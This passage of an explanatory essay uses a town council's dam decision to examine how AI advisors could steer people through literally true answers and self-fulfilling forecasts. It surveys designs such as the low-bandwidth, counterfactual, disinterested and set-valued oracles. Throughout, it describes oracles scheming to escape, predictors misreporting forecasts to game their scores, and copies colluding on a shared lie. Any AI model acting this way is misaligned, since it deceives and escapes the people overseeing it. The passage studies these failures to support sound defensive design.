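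American courts put this burden on the person asking. In a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case, a lawyer had asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a large personal account for over five years. The court ruled unanimously that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means it to mislead, and that questioners have to word their questions precisely enough to get what they want. Under the judgment, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, it is the lawyer's responsibility "to recognize the evasion" and bring the witness back to the point.

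The council's clerk could learn to do the same, since anyone who compares Bronston's answer with the question can see that the answer is about the company, not him. But if the council asks whether any inspection has found a fault, a plain "no" contains no evasion for the clerk to recognize. A cross-examining lawyer also usually has some idea of what the witness may be hiding, and the council may not.

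### Could the council learn to take answers literally?

The councillors might get used to a literal advisor, just as people who work with databases learn that "no faults on record" may mean only that there are no records. Speakers can also cancel an implicature. "Some athletes smoke" normally implies that not all do, but the speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction. The town could try to cancel every implicature at once by posting a notice in the council chamber that the advisor's answers carry only their literal meaning.

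The notice would help, but probably not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognizing what a speaker means is commonly "automatic and effortless", whether the speaker says it or implies it. Ignoring what an answer implies therefore takes more effort than understanding it, and the council would have to make that effort with every answer for years.

People also can't just unlearn a short list of implicatures, because the same words imply different things in different conversations. If somebody asks whether you know that all athletes smoke, "Some athletes smoke" suggests you don't know about the rest. And the farmers and householders, who will read the advisor's answers in the local newspaper, may never have seen the notice.

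A better precaution would be for the clerk to write under each answer what it leaves open. Under the "no" about inspections, the clerk would write that either inspections found no fault or there were no inspections. Somebody would then surely ask which. This works as long as the clerk can think of the possibilities. If the advisor truthfully says that the concrete passed every test in the building code, a clerk who has never heard of the reaction that swells old concrete won't add that the code may not test for it.

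Taking everything literally also means giving up implicatures, which are usually true and save a great deal of time. When a speaker who tries not to mislead says "some of the gates leak", the council can infer that at least one doesn't, but it would have to ask a strictly literal advisor about that separately.

The town could instead hold the advisor responsible for what people will conclude from its answers, so that it would have to mention that nobody has inspected the dam. Most people would probably prefer this advisor. In the first experiment by Rogers and colleagues, sellers who discovered that a buyer had misled them with true statements lost about as much interest in dealing with the buyer again as those who discovered a lie, so a misled council is unlikely to accept the defense that every answer was literally true. But to avoid false impressions, the advisor has to predict what the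 councillors will believe after each possible wording and choose its words accordingly, which literal answering was meant to make unnecessary.

### Counting the possible answers

If the town can't remove all of the advisor's choices, it can limit their number by requiring very short answers. An advisor that can give only *n* different answers can select among at most *n* outcomes, because each answer leads to one outcome and several may lead to the same one. Greater intelligence helps the advisor choose among those outcomes but doesn't increase their number.

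The count of possible responses has to include everything the council might react to. If the advisor may decline to answer, a yes-or-no question has three possible responses. If it can also choose which second of a minute to reply in, and the councillors notice the delay, "yes" and "no" become 120 different signals. The clerk should therefore collect the answers and read them out at a fixed time.

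For comparison, a message of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^400 possible versions. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many for anyone to check.

The protection the limit gives depends on the decision. If the town is choosing among fifty plans for the valley, a single yes or no can lead it to at most two of them. But the vote on the dam has only two likely results, repair and removal, so one yes or no may be enough for the advisor to choose between them. Short answers protect best against an advisor that needs to bring about something unusual and complicated, such as its own release.

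### The low-bandwidth oracle

The best-known design of this kind, the low-bandwidth oracle, is meant to address that danger. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape more than anything else, and could write at least one message that would get somebody to release it. They therefore let it choose only from a list of permitted answers that contains no such message.

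The most extreme version limits the list of permitted answers to "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't explain how to make that estimate. It looks difficult to make when the system is much better than its designers at predicting how people will react.

The list also partly defines the question, and a reward defines the rest. For example, if the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, the implicit question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. When the week is over, the oracle gets a reward of 1 if its pick did best, 0 if it did worst, and something in between otherwise, and the episode ends.

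The oracle must optimize only for the reward for its current answer. If it also optimized for later rewards, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. For example, it might give a town excellent advice about drains for ten years so that people would trust a later answer about the oracle's own confinement.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a comparison for questions whose answers are hard to grade. If the oracle has to pick the most promising research project from a list, its users could fund both its pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick turns out. The users can judge what counts as better entirely subjectively. This wouldn't work for the dam, because the town can't try both keeping it and removing it.

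Limiting the reward to one episode removes the motive for long plans, but not every motive to influence people. The people who ask will act on the answer before the oracle gets its reward, so the oracle may gain by giving a self-fulfilling answer. A permitted answer may be unable to get the oracle released, but it can still decide a close vote. The list of permitted answers was designed to prevent escape, so it offers much less protection to a town worried about the dam.

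### Why two safe answers may not be safe together

Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so 5 bits allow 32 different messages. Their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might be tempted to ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half.

Armstrong and O'Rourke explain how limiting oracles to short answers can fail. We can be confident that each of the 32 short messages is safe without being confident about all 1,024 pairs of them, because two messages that are safe alone can be dangerous together. If nobody can grade the first oracle's answer until the second has answered, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when someone reads the whole message.

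The problem disappears if people can check the first half before asking for the second. They run the first oracle, reward it, and shut it down before turning to the next. Such a system therefore works best on questions that divide into small parts, each of which people can check independently before they go on. The council's main question isn't like that, because the council may not learn whether the dam has a hidden fault until long after the vote.

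True answers can also combine to change a vote. Suppose a town council favors repairing a dam and asks whether removal is cheaper and whether the dam might have a hidden fault. A "yes" to either question alone would leave the council in favor of repair, but a "yes" to both could produce a majority for removal. The town would miss this if it tested the effect of each answer separately.

### Thirty questions

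One yes-or-no question has two possible answers, but ten have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and thirty have 1,073,741,824. A council that asks its advisor thirty such questions in one evening therefore lets it choose among more than a billion possible messages, even though each answer is one word.

But the advisor can choose among these combinations only where the truth leaves an answer open. If each of the thirty questions has exactly one true answer and the advisor gives it, only one of the billion combinations is available. This holds even if the council bases later questions on earlier answers, because those answers were also fixed. If six of the questions contain a vague word that lets the advisor defend either a yes or a no, and the rest have one true answer, it can choose among 2^6, or 64, combinations. In general, the number of available combinations is the number of admissible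 answers to each question multiplied together, so a question with only one admissible answer doesn't increase the total.

The proposal needs both literal answers to precise questions and a limit on length. A length limit alone only slows the advisor down, since enough short answers can carry any message. Literal answers must also be short because a single loose word in a question can allow thousands of different explanations.

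The smaller count also depends on the advisor telling the truth. A council that can't check the answers must allow for all billion combinations, because an advisor willing to lie can use any of them. Even if only one of the thirty questions is open, the advisor still decides what happens to the dam if the ninth councillor's vote depends on that question.

### What the council gives up

Limiting an advisor to literal, very short answers makes it much less useful. The council needs up to seven yes-or-no questions to learn the chance of a hidden fault to the nearest whole percent, with each question halving the range that remains. That is tolerable for finding a number, but yes-or-no answers can't provide an explanation. The advisor can confirm that the concrete is swelling but can't tell a councillor what that means or how engineers discovered it.

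Very short answers suit some jobs well. If human engineers have drawn up twenty repair plans, an advisor can identify the one most likely to last in fewer than 5 bits, and the engineers can explain the plan themselves. Choosing among ideas that people have already had leaves most of the advisor's knowledge unused, but it may still be quite valuable.

Literal answers, like answers that follow the asker's wording, leave the framing to whoever writes the question. If the chance of a hidden fault is 4 percent, the only true answer is "yes" whether the council asks if the chance is above 3 percent or below 5 percent. The first "yes" will sound like a warning and the second like reassurance, so the wording may swing the vote even though the advisor has chosen nothing.

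This is an improvement in one respect. The council hears only one of the answers a freer advisor could have given, but it can read a draft question and amend it like any other motion before anybody knows the answer. If the farmers and householders can't agree on the wording, the council can ask both questions, and the advisor will still have nothing to choose.

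## Answers that change what they describe

A precise question about the dam's concrete has one true answer, whatever the advisor says, but a question about the town's future may have several, because the council acts on the answer. Suppose the council asks whether most of the forty farms will still be working in ten years. If the advisor says yes, the council will decide that the water is worth paying for and repair the dam, and the farms will survive. If the advisor says no, the council will remove the dam rather than spend 12 million on farms it expects to close, and the farms will close for lack of water. Either answer would come true, so the advisor can decide the vote without saying anything false or vague.

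Both answers are performative predictions, which change the probability of what they predict once people learn of them. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), scholars have argued since the 1920s about whether public forecasts of social events can be correct. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist. For an advisor, the bigger problem is that more than one forecast may be correct.

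### A bank run with three true forecasts

In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes

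f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces 50 percent, for example, the chance of a run becomes 47.6 percent, so the forecast is slightly wrong. A forecast that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it is a fixed point. Here the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent, because at each of these values one of the three brackets is zero. An honest AI could announce any of the three.

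The middle forecast, 60 percent, is unstable. If the AI announces 61 percent instead, the actual chance becomes 61.2 percent, and if the AI keeps correcting its forecast to match, the forecast will end up at 90 percent. If it starts just below 60, it will end up at 10.

There is always at least one fixed point if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the true chance of the outcome. The true chance can't be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range. But if people react to a cutoff, there may be no correct forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. Any forecast above 70 percent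 triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20 percent, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90 percent, so no forecast is correct.

### What a scoring rule rewards

The usual way to grade forecasts is with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who can't affect the outcome get their best average score by reporting what they believe. One proper rule, the quadratic score, doubles the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, then subtracts the square of the probability it gave to each possible outcome. A forecast of a 90 percent chance of a run scores 0.98 if the run happens and −0.62 if it doesn't.

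Applying this rule to the bank gives the following average scores, by simple arithmetic:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 0.82 |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 0.52 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.82 |
| 100 percent | 94.6 percent | 0.89 |

The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent score the same, though a run is nine times as likely after the second. A forecast of 100 percent is false but scores higher than any other. An AI that maximized its score would therefore mislead the newspaper's readers and nearly guarantee a run.

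If *p* is the announced chance and *q* is the actual chance after the announcement, the average score is q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)². The first two terms measure how predictable the event is, and the last penalizes inaccuracy. Announcing 100 percent instead of 90 raises the predictability from 0.820 to 0.898 and adds a penalty of only 0.006.

This can happen even when there is only one honest forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models forecasts that move an event's probability toward the forecast value. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance if nobody makes a forecast, and a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way toward the forecast value. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is 70 percent. By Chan's formula, however, the forecast with the best quadratic score is 80 percent, which raises the actual chance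 to 72.5 percent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some cases. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the score-maximizing forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent. A small exaggeration lowers the score very little, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain in predictability grows in direct proportion to the error. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

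Researchers have proposed partial remedies. Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes for yes-or-no events over which a forecast has limited influence. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan suggests paying forecasters a flat fee and penalizing them if an audit finds that they misreported. But the auditor would need some idea of the true probability, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to penalize software. Even a perfect remedy would only ensure honesty, and an honest AI could still choose whether to forecast a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of a run.

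A real system might not exploit its influence, since developers usually train predictors on past events, which no new forecast can change. But Hudson lists several ways it could happen. For example, a system might learn to search for high-scoring answers, or developers might keep whichever of many systems scored best in use. In the intensive care unit, a system that exploited its influence would announce exactly 70 percent, the closest it can get to 90 without triggering the extra care, and most of these patients would die.

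### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who designed the low-bandwidth oracle, also proposed a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. After each answer, a random draw determines what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, in what they call an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. Instead, an automatic system records it, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

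The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing readers, and does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction. The question of what would happen in that case has one true answer even where the original question has three, because an unread forecast can't start or stop a bank run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people do read them, each company earns 70 percent of its original amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 4.2 plus 3.6, or 7.8, if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the ones people read.

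The forecast for this company would have to be 10.5 to be correct after publication, since 4.2 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. Publishing this accurate forecast would change the company's profit more than publishing the counterfactual one, raising it by 4.5 instead of 1.8.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody reads it, which is false as soon as somebody does. To say what would happen to the farms if nobody read its answer, the oracle has to predict how the council would vote without advice. If the council was leaning toward removal, the oracle will say that the farms are going to close. The councillors may take this as a fact about farming, though it mostly reflects how they were already likely to vote, and vote for removal with more confidence.

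Still, this design removes aimed steering as long as the oracle seeks only its reward and can't tamper with the automatic grader. It also removes most foreseen steering. The oracle may well know how readers will react, but only one answer earns the full reward, so it has no choice between answers.

The main difficulty is making the erasures real. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment even when they never see the answer. In the farm case, the council would sometimes have to vote without hearing the advice it had asked for, and the grader would then have to wait ten years.

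People who lose an answer will also be tempted to ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid because the first oracle could anticipate the second answer and predict a world in which people had read it. Rubi and Johannes add in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that operators could do this by accident if they ask the same question in different words, and that using several oracles could cause the same problem. Suppose two rival firms each ask a counterfactual oracle about the company that would have earned 6. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast goes unread but that people read the other one. Those assumptions are consistent only if both oracles forecast 10.5, the self-fulfilling number, although neither has any reason to seek it. In the bank example, two such oracles could settle on any of the three fixed points.

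### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A more ambitious approach is to train a system that never develops an interest in the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a system called the Scientist AI, whose central part, the predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true.

The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, where each item is either an observed fact or a record that somebody said something. It therefore treats a sentence like "I must not let them switch me off" as evidence about whoever wrote it, not as a pattern to imitate. Training pushes the predictor toward the probabilities that Bayes's rule would give on this data. Nothing in the training depends on what happens after people hear a prediction. If a prediction changes events, developers may add those events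 to the data for a later system, but they can't use them to grade or select the current one.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, in three steps:

1. Serious harm of the kind they consider requires many errors that fit together, such as judging a long series of dangerous actions safe.
2. Among all predictors with a given overall accuracy, only a tiny fraction make errors that fit together in this way.
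3. Training has no reason to favor that fraction, because it never rewards consequences.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest such fraction multiplied by a factor for how much training concentrates on it. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to make 100 critical mistakes about each of 100 users to cause harm. If each mistake had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Real mistakes aren't independent, and they present the number only as an illustration.

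The paper acknowledges the limits of its argument. Nobody can directly compute either quantity in the bound, and the claim that the dangerous fraction is small is still a conjecture. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. It also assumes that nobody has selected the data to push the answers in a particular direction.

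For the town, the first step matters most. A catastrophe may require thousands of errors that fit together, but a single error can decide a close vote. If the correct chance that the farms survive is 52 percent and the ninth councillor will vote for repair at 50 percent or more, an estimate three points too low will lead the council to remove the dam. Predictors of ordinary quality often make errors this large. But the errors wouldn't be directed toward any particular outcome, so they should mostly cancel out over many votes unless the data are consistently slanted.

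The formal definition of disinterest doesn't rule out all steering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one place left or right at each step, where any forecast between 25 and 75 percent is self-fulfilling. A disinterested predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't push the number toward plus five from either side. It could still push the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

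### Who picks among the true forecasts?

A predictor with no stake in the outcome has no basis for choosing between a 10 percent chance of a bank run and a 90 percent chance, but the newspaper still has to print a forecast. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor answer questions of the form "If the newspaper announced 10 percent, how likely would a run be?" Separate code then looks for announcements that would remain correct once published. If there are none, the code can choose the one that comes closest. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria that people can audit, and the suggested criteria include a lower predicted chance of harm.

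Under this code, the forecast for the bank would be 10 percent, and hardly anybody would complain. But this is aimed steering, because the code selects the forecast by what people will do after hearing it. The important difference from a scheming advisor is that people wrote the aim down and others can read it. For the farms, "yes" leads to repair and "no" leads to removal, so the code has to determine which is less harmful. Whoever defined harm will then have weighed the farms against the houses and settled the vote before the council met.

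Rubi and Johannes note that picking the forecast that is better for humanity requires telling a machine what people value, which is the problem oracles were supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues accept that humans must make the difficult decision of how to define harm.

Someone could instead write a rule that ignores consequences, but following it could still have terrible ones. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the same project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues suggest picking the prediction that commits least about the future. If that means the one closest to even odds, the newspaper would announce a 60 percent chance of a run and a run would follow, though a published forecast of 10 percent would have been just as accurate.

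Philosophers of science have discussed the same choice for human experts. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) describes an economist whose forecast may cause a bank run. It also describes a "strategy of manipulation", under which such forecasters should worry less about accuracy and more about the effects of what they say. *Performative Power in Science* argues that scientists should avoid very harmful effects, but that a democratic society should spread responsibility for the power of their results more widely. That seems right for the town too. If code has to choose among true forecasts, the council should set the criteria publicly and in advance, as it would for a standing order on wording.

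The predictor also can't explain anything by itself. In the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, a second component generates hypotheses and arguments, and the predictor estimates whether they are true. They don't require this generator to be as neutral as the predictor, since the predictor can filter out its false claims. This check catches falsehoods, but a one-sided selection of true arguments would pass it.

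An earlier paper from Bengio's team, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested having the system predict a world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, and withholding answers that would influence elections. One commenter objected that a predictor might still be free to pick among several models of the world that fit the data equally well but give different answers. If it were intelligent enough, nobody could tell whether it was using that freedom. The newer design reduces this worry by training toward a single set of probabilities that averages over the possible models. But an actual predictor will only approximate those probabilities, and the council can't check how close the approximation is.

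### Reporting a range instead of choosing

Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one, to try to leave it nothing to choose. The proposal isn't meant to stop answers from influencing people, since people ask in order to be influenced.

People who hear the set may act on only part of it. The set must contain the probability that would result from each part they might act on, and nothing else. Many sets can meet this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered collections, guarantees that there is a smallest one. The oracle always reports the smallest.

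One can build this set from the bottom up. Suppose the bank has a 40 percent chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, so 40 is the first member. If readers heard "40 percent", the chance would become 35.5 percent, so 35.5 goes in too. One then works out the chance of a run if readers heard 35.5 alone, or both numbers, and adds the results. This continues until no new numbers appear, though the process may approach its limit without reaching it.

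The result can be a messy scatter of numbers, so Heitzig also considers oracles that report only an unbroken range. This range is simple to find if a higher forecast never makes the event less likely and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the individual numbers in it would. It then runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the bank, the corrections go from 40 to 35.5, then 30.4, and eventually to 10, so the newspaper would print "between 10 and 40 percent".

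This is much less useful than a single number. A depositor who would withdraw her money at 30 percent still doesn't know what to do. The range also depends heavily on how likely the outcome would have been without a forecast. If that likelihood was 59 percent, the newspaper would print "between 10 and 59 percent", but if it was 61, it would print "between 61 and 90 percent". The jump reflects a real tipping point in depositors' behavior, but it also means that a two-point error in estimating that likelihood could turn a fairly calm forecast into an alarming one.

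Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true. With no forecast, the chance is 40 percent. The smallest set includes 10 percent but neither 80 nor 90, so the founder never learns that the higher forecasts would also have come true. Heitzig defends this by arguing that someone who starts from the no-forecast case and keeps correcting the estimate would never reach them. A more even-handed version includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but the answer is then "between 10 and 90 percent", so she learns almost nothing.

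Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision", so someone still has to make it. But they make it once for all questions, which leaves far less room for steering than choosing separately for each one.

The predictions that go into the construction are harder to control. To build the set, the oracle must estimate what people would do after many announcements that nobody will ever make. Events can test only the estimate for the announcement that people actually hear. Heitzig lists this as an open question, and Fornasiere and colleagues also say that nobody has solved how to ensure accurate answers to such what-if questions. An oracle optimizing for a particular outcome could bias the untested estimates and still follow the rule perfectly. Heitzig therefore proposes combining the rule with a disinterested predictor, with the rule replacing the audited criteria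 for choosing among fixed points.

### One bank under five rules

Suppose again that the bank has a 40 percent chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. With the same response curve, the designs then give very different results.

| Design | What the newspaper prints | Chance of a run afterwards | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that maximizes its score | 100 percent | 94.6 percent | The predictor's own score |
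| Counterfactual oracle | 40 percent | 35.5 percent | What would happen with no forecast |
| Disinterested predictor, with code that minimizes harm | 10 percent | 10 percent | Whoever defined harm |
| Disinterested predictor, with code that commits to as little as possible | 60 percent | 60 percent | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Set-valued oracle | 10 to 40 percent | Somewhere from 10 to 40 percent | The chance with no forecast, and a rule fixed in advance |

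Only the first predictor steers for its own purposes. The counterfactual and set-valued oracles come closest to removing foreseen steering as well, because they leave the predictor with only one correct announcement. With a disinterested predictor, the people who write the code set the rule for choosing among correct announcements. They steer deliberately if the rule minimizes harm, and even if it ignores harm, they are responsible for a result they could have foreseen.

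The one rule that openly steers people toward an outcome produces the best outcome in the table. Such steering is easy to defend for the bank, because nearly everyone in a town wants its bank to survive. People want different things for the dam, so the council has more reason to accept a vaguer or less accurate answer that nobody chose for its effect.

### Asking about each option separately

The council has an advantage over the bank's depositors because it makes one decision as a body. It can ask whether the farms will survive if it repairs the dam and whether they will survive if it removes the dam, instead of just asking whether they will survive. The forecast influences the farms mainly through the vote, so specifying the outcome of the vote in each question mostly stops the answer from changing what it describes and leaves each question with roughly one true answer.

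But a single predictor may now gain by lying about one of the options. Hudson describes an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that can be adapted to the dam. Suppose the town's school has a 50 percent chance of staying open if the council repairs the dam and a 25 percent chance if the council removes it, and that the council cares most about the school. The predictor is scored only on the option the council picks, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, the council repairs the dam and the average score is −0.69. If it falsely says that repair gives the school only a 20 percent chance, the council removes the dam and the average score rises to −0.56, because an outcome with a 25 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 50 percent chance. Nobody will catch the lie, because the council never tries repair. Othman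 and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single predictor if the council always picks the option with the best forecast.

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and subtracts the average score of the others from each predictor's score. A predictor then gains nothing by making the future more predictable, because that raises every score equally. It can gain only by being more accurate than the others about the option the council picks. In one version, the council believes the more favorable of two forecasts for each option. If one predictor forecasts that repair gives the school a 20 percent chance and the other honestly forecasts 50 percent, the council still repairs the dam, and the dishonest predictor's score averages −0.22.

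Hudson proves that when the predictors all know the same things and each maximizes its own score, the council ends up with the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those in which one predictor's gain is another's loss can achieve this. Developers are therefore unlikely to find such a rule by accident.

In small simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition steered users toward actions with predictable outcomes. As a result, the models became more accurate about whichever action the user chose but less accurate overall, and the benefit to users stopped growing. With competition, accuracy and the benefit to users both kept rising. Competition also undid manipulation that a model had already learned.

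This removes aimed steering by predictors that seek only a high score. It also leaves little room for foreseen steering in the numbers, because each predictor scores best by reporting one particular probability for the chosen option. But if two copies of an advisor both wanted the dam removed, they could tell the same lie about repair and each score zero, just as they would if both were honest. Hudson's proof assumes that each copy would abandon the shared lie to get a better score.

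The list of options also has to be detailed enough. Hudson (2024), the preprint of the same paper, gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant she would enjoy but not which dish. A predictor could tell her that she won't enjoy her meal, which would lead her to order something cheap and make the prediction true. Likewise, a forecast about "repair" doesn't specify how much the council spends on it, so a gloomy forecast might lead the council to choose the cheapest repair. Hudson shows that people can search even a very long list with relatively few comparisons by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the better option.

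People outside the council may also act on the answer. If the newspaper reports that the farms have a 30 percent chance of surviving even with a repaired dam, some farmers may sell their land, which would lower the chance further. The council can specify its own vote in the question, but it can't specify what each of forty farmers will decide after reading the answer.

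## Checks the asker can hold: disclosure, warnings and rival advisors

The council can't look inside its advisor to see whether the builders removed every way of steering. It could try to notice any steering and correct for it, as a shopper discounts what a salesman says. Shoppers can do this partly because they know what the salesman wants, so the simplest check is disclosure of the advisor's interests.

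### Disclosing an interest

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested disclosure with two imaginary index funds. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two fund providers. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent. Someone investing 45 units does better with the first provider, because 91 percent of 43 is more than 97 percent of 39, while someone investing 100 does better with the second. Both funds tracked the same index, so each investor had one right choice whatever the market did.

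Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the right fund. Others first talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, not knowing that the researchers had told it to promote one of the funds. In this group, 87 percent chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the right fund, but only 34 percent did when it promoted the wrong one.

In another version, investors knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. This made no measurable difference. When the bank's chatbot promoted the wrong fund, 35 percent chose correctly. About 3,700 people took part, but 1,400 of them played banks or human advisors, so these results come from the other 2,300.

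Being good at the task didn't protect people either. Among investors who had invested enough to make the second provider the better choice, 88 percent chose correctly on their own, but only 48 percent did after talking to a chatbot that promoted the wrong fund.

The disclosure left out which fund would earn the bank its bonus. An investor who knows only that the bank has an interest can't tell whether to follow the chatbot or do the opposite. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a fuller disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated had no effect, probably because nearly everyone already knew. But when people saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions,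 including the policy it would promote and the order to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points.

Knowing which way an advisor is steering doesn't always help people resist. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22 percent of people chose one, compared with 61 percent when a chatbot promoted them. When people using the chatbot were warned and the books were labeled "Sponsored", the figure was 56 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Readers may have had little reason to resist because a sponsored book may be just as enjoyable as any other. People would probably care more about being talked out of their political views.

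Researchers have studied disclosure for longer with nudges. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments that mostly compared a nudge with the same nudge plus a message explaining it. Disclosed nudges generally worked just as well. In one exception, 62 percent of people gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity when giving was the default, but only 50 percent did when a message pointed out the default. In a few other experiments, disclosure made people more likely to follow the nudge.

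Michaelsen doubts that this settles the matter, because many participants didn't take in what they read. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. Other participants may have spotted the supposedly hidden nudge without being told, as 71 percent of students did with one default. If so, these experiments compared two groups that knew much the same about the nudge.

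A disclosure can itself influence people. In one study Michaelsen describes, disclosing a default seemed to affect behavior more than the default did. If the council asked its advisor to explain how each answer might sway its members, the advisor would have to choose among many true explanations, and it could predict how they would vote after each one.

### A short warning

People can be warned about an advisor even if nobody knows its goals. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short paragraph before they talked to a chatbot. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt the models to persuade, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue.

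In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change people's views on housing or on one of fifteen other political topics. Pooling the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in views by 48 percent. People's trust in generative AI as a whole hardly fell.

In the second experiment, some people read a more specific warning that also told them which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the specific one by 3.5, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. This may not count against the idea that people need to know the direction, because most people probably noticed it within a message or two. The chatbot argued against whatever view a person had started with, unless that view was near the middle of the scale.

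The council might not get that clue. An advisor that opens with the fault instead of the farms isn't visibly arguing for anything.

### Would a warning work on a better advisor?

In all these experiments, somebody had told the chatbot to push people toward something, and resisting it was usually sensible. If the advisor has no known bias, a warned councillor doesn't know what to correct for. She can only give everything it says less weight, which can be a serious mistake when the advisor is right. Suppose she will vote to remove a dam if she thinks the chance of a hidden fault is at least 50 percent, and the advisor truthfully reports a crack that should raise her estimate from 4 percent to 60. If a warning makes her move only half as far, she stops at 32 percent and votes to repair the dam when she should vote to remove it.

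The fund experiment shows how much people could lose this way. The chatbot that misled investors when it promoted the wrong fund also raised the share of correct choices from 64 to 87 percent when it promoted the right one. Orchinik and Rand accept that a better warning would make people more discerning instead of more skeptical in general. They also note that their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so warnings may work differently on questions of fact.

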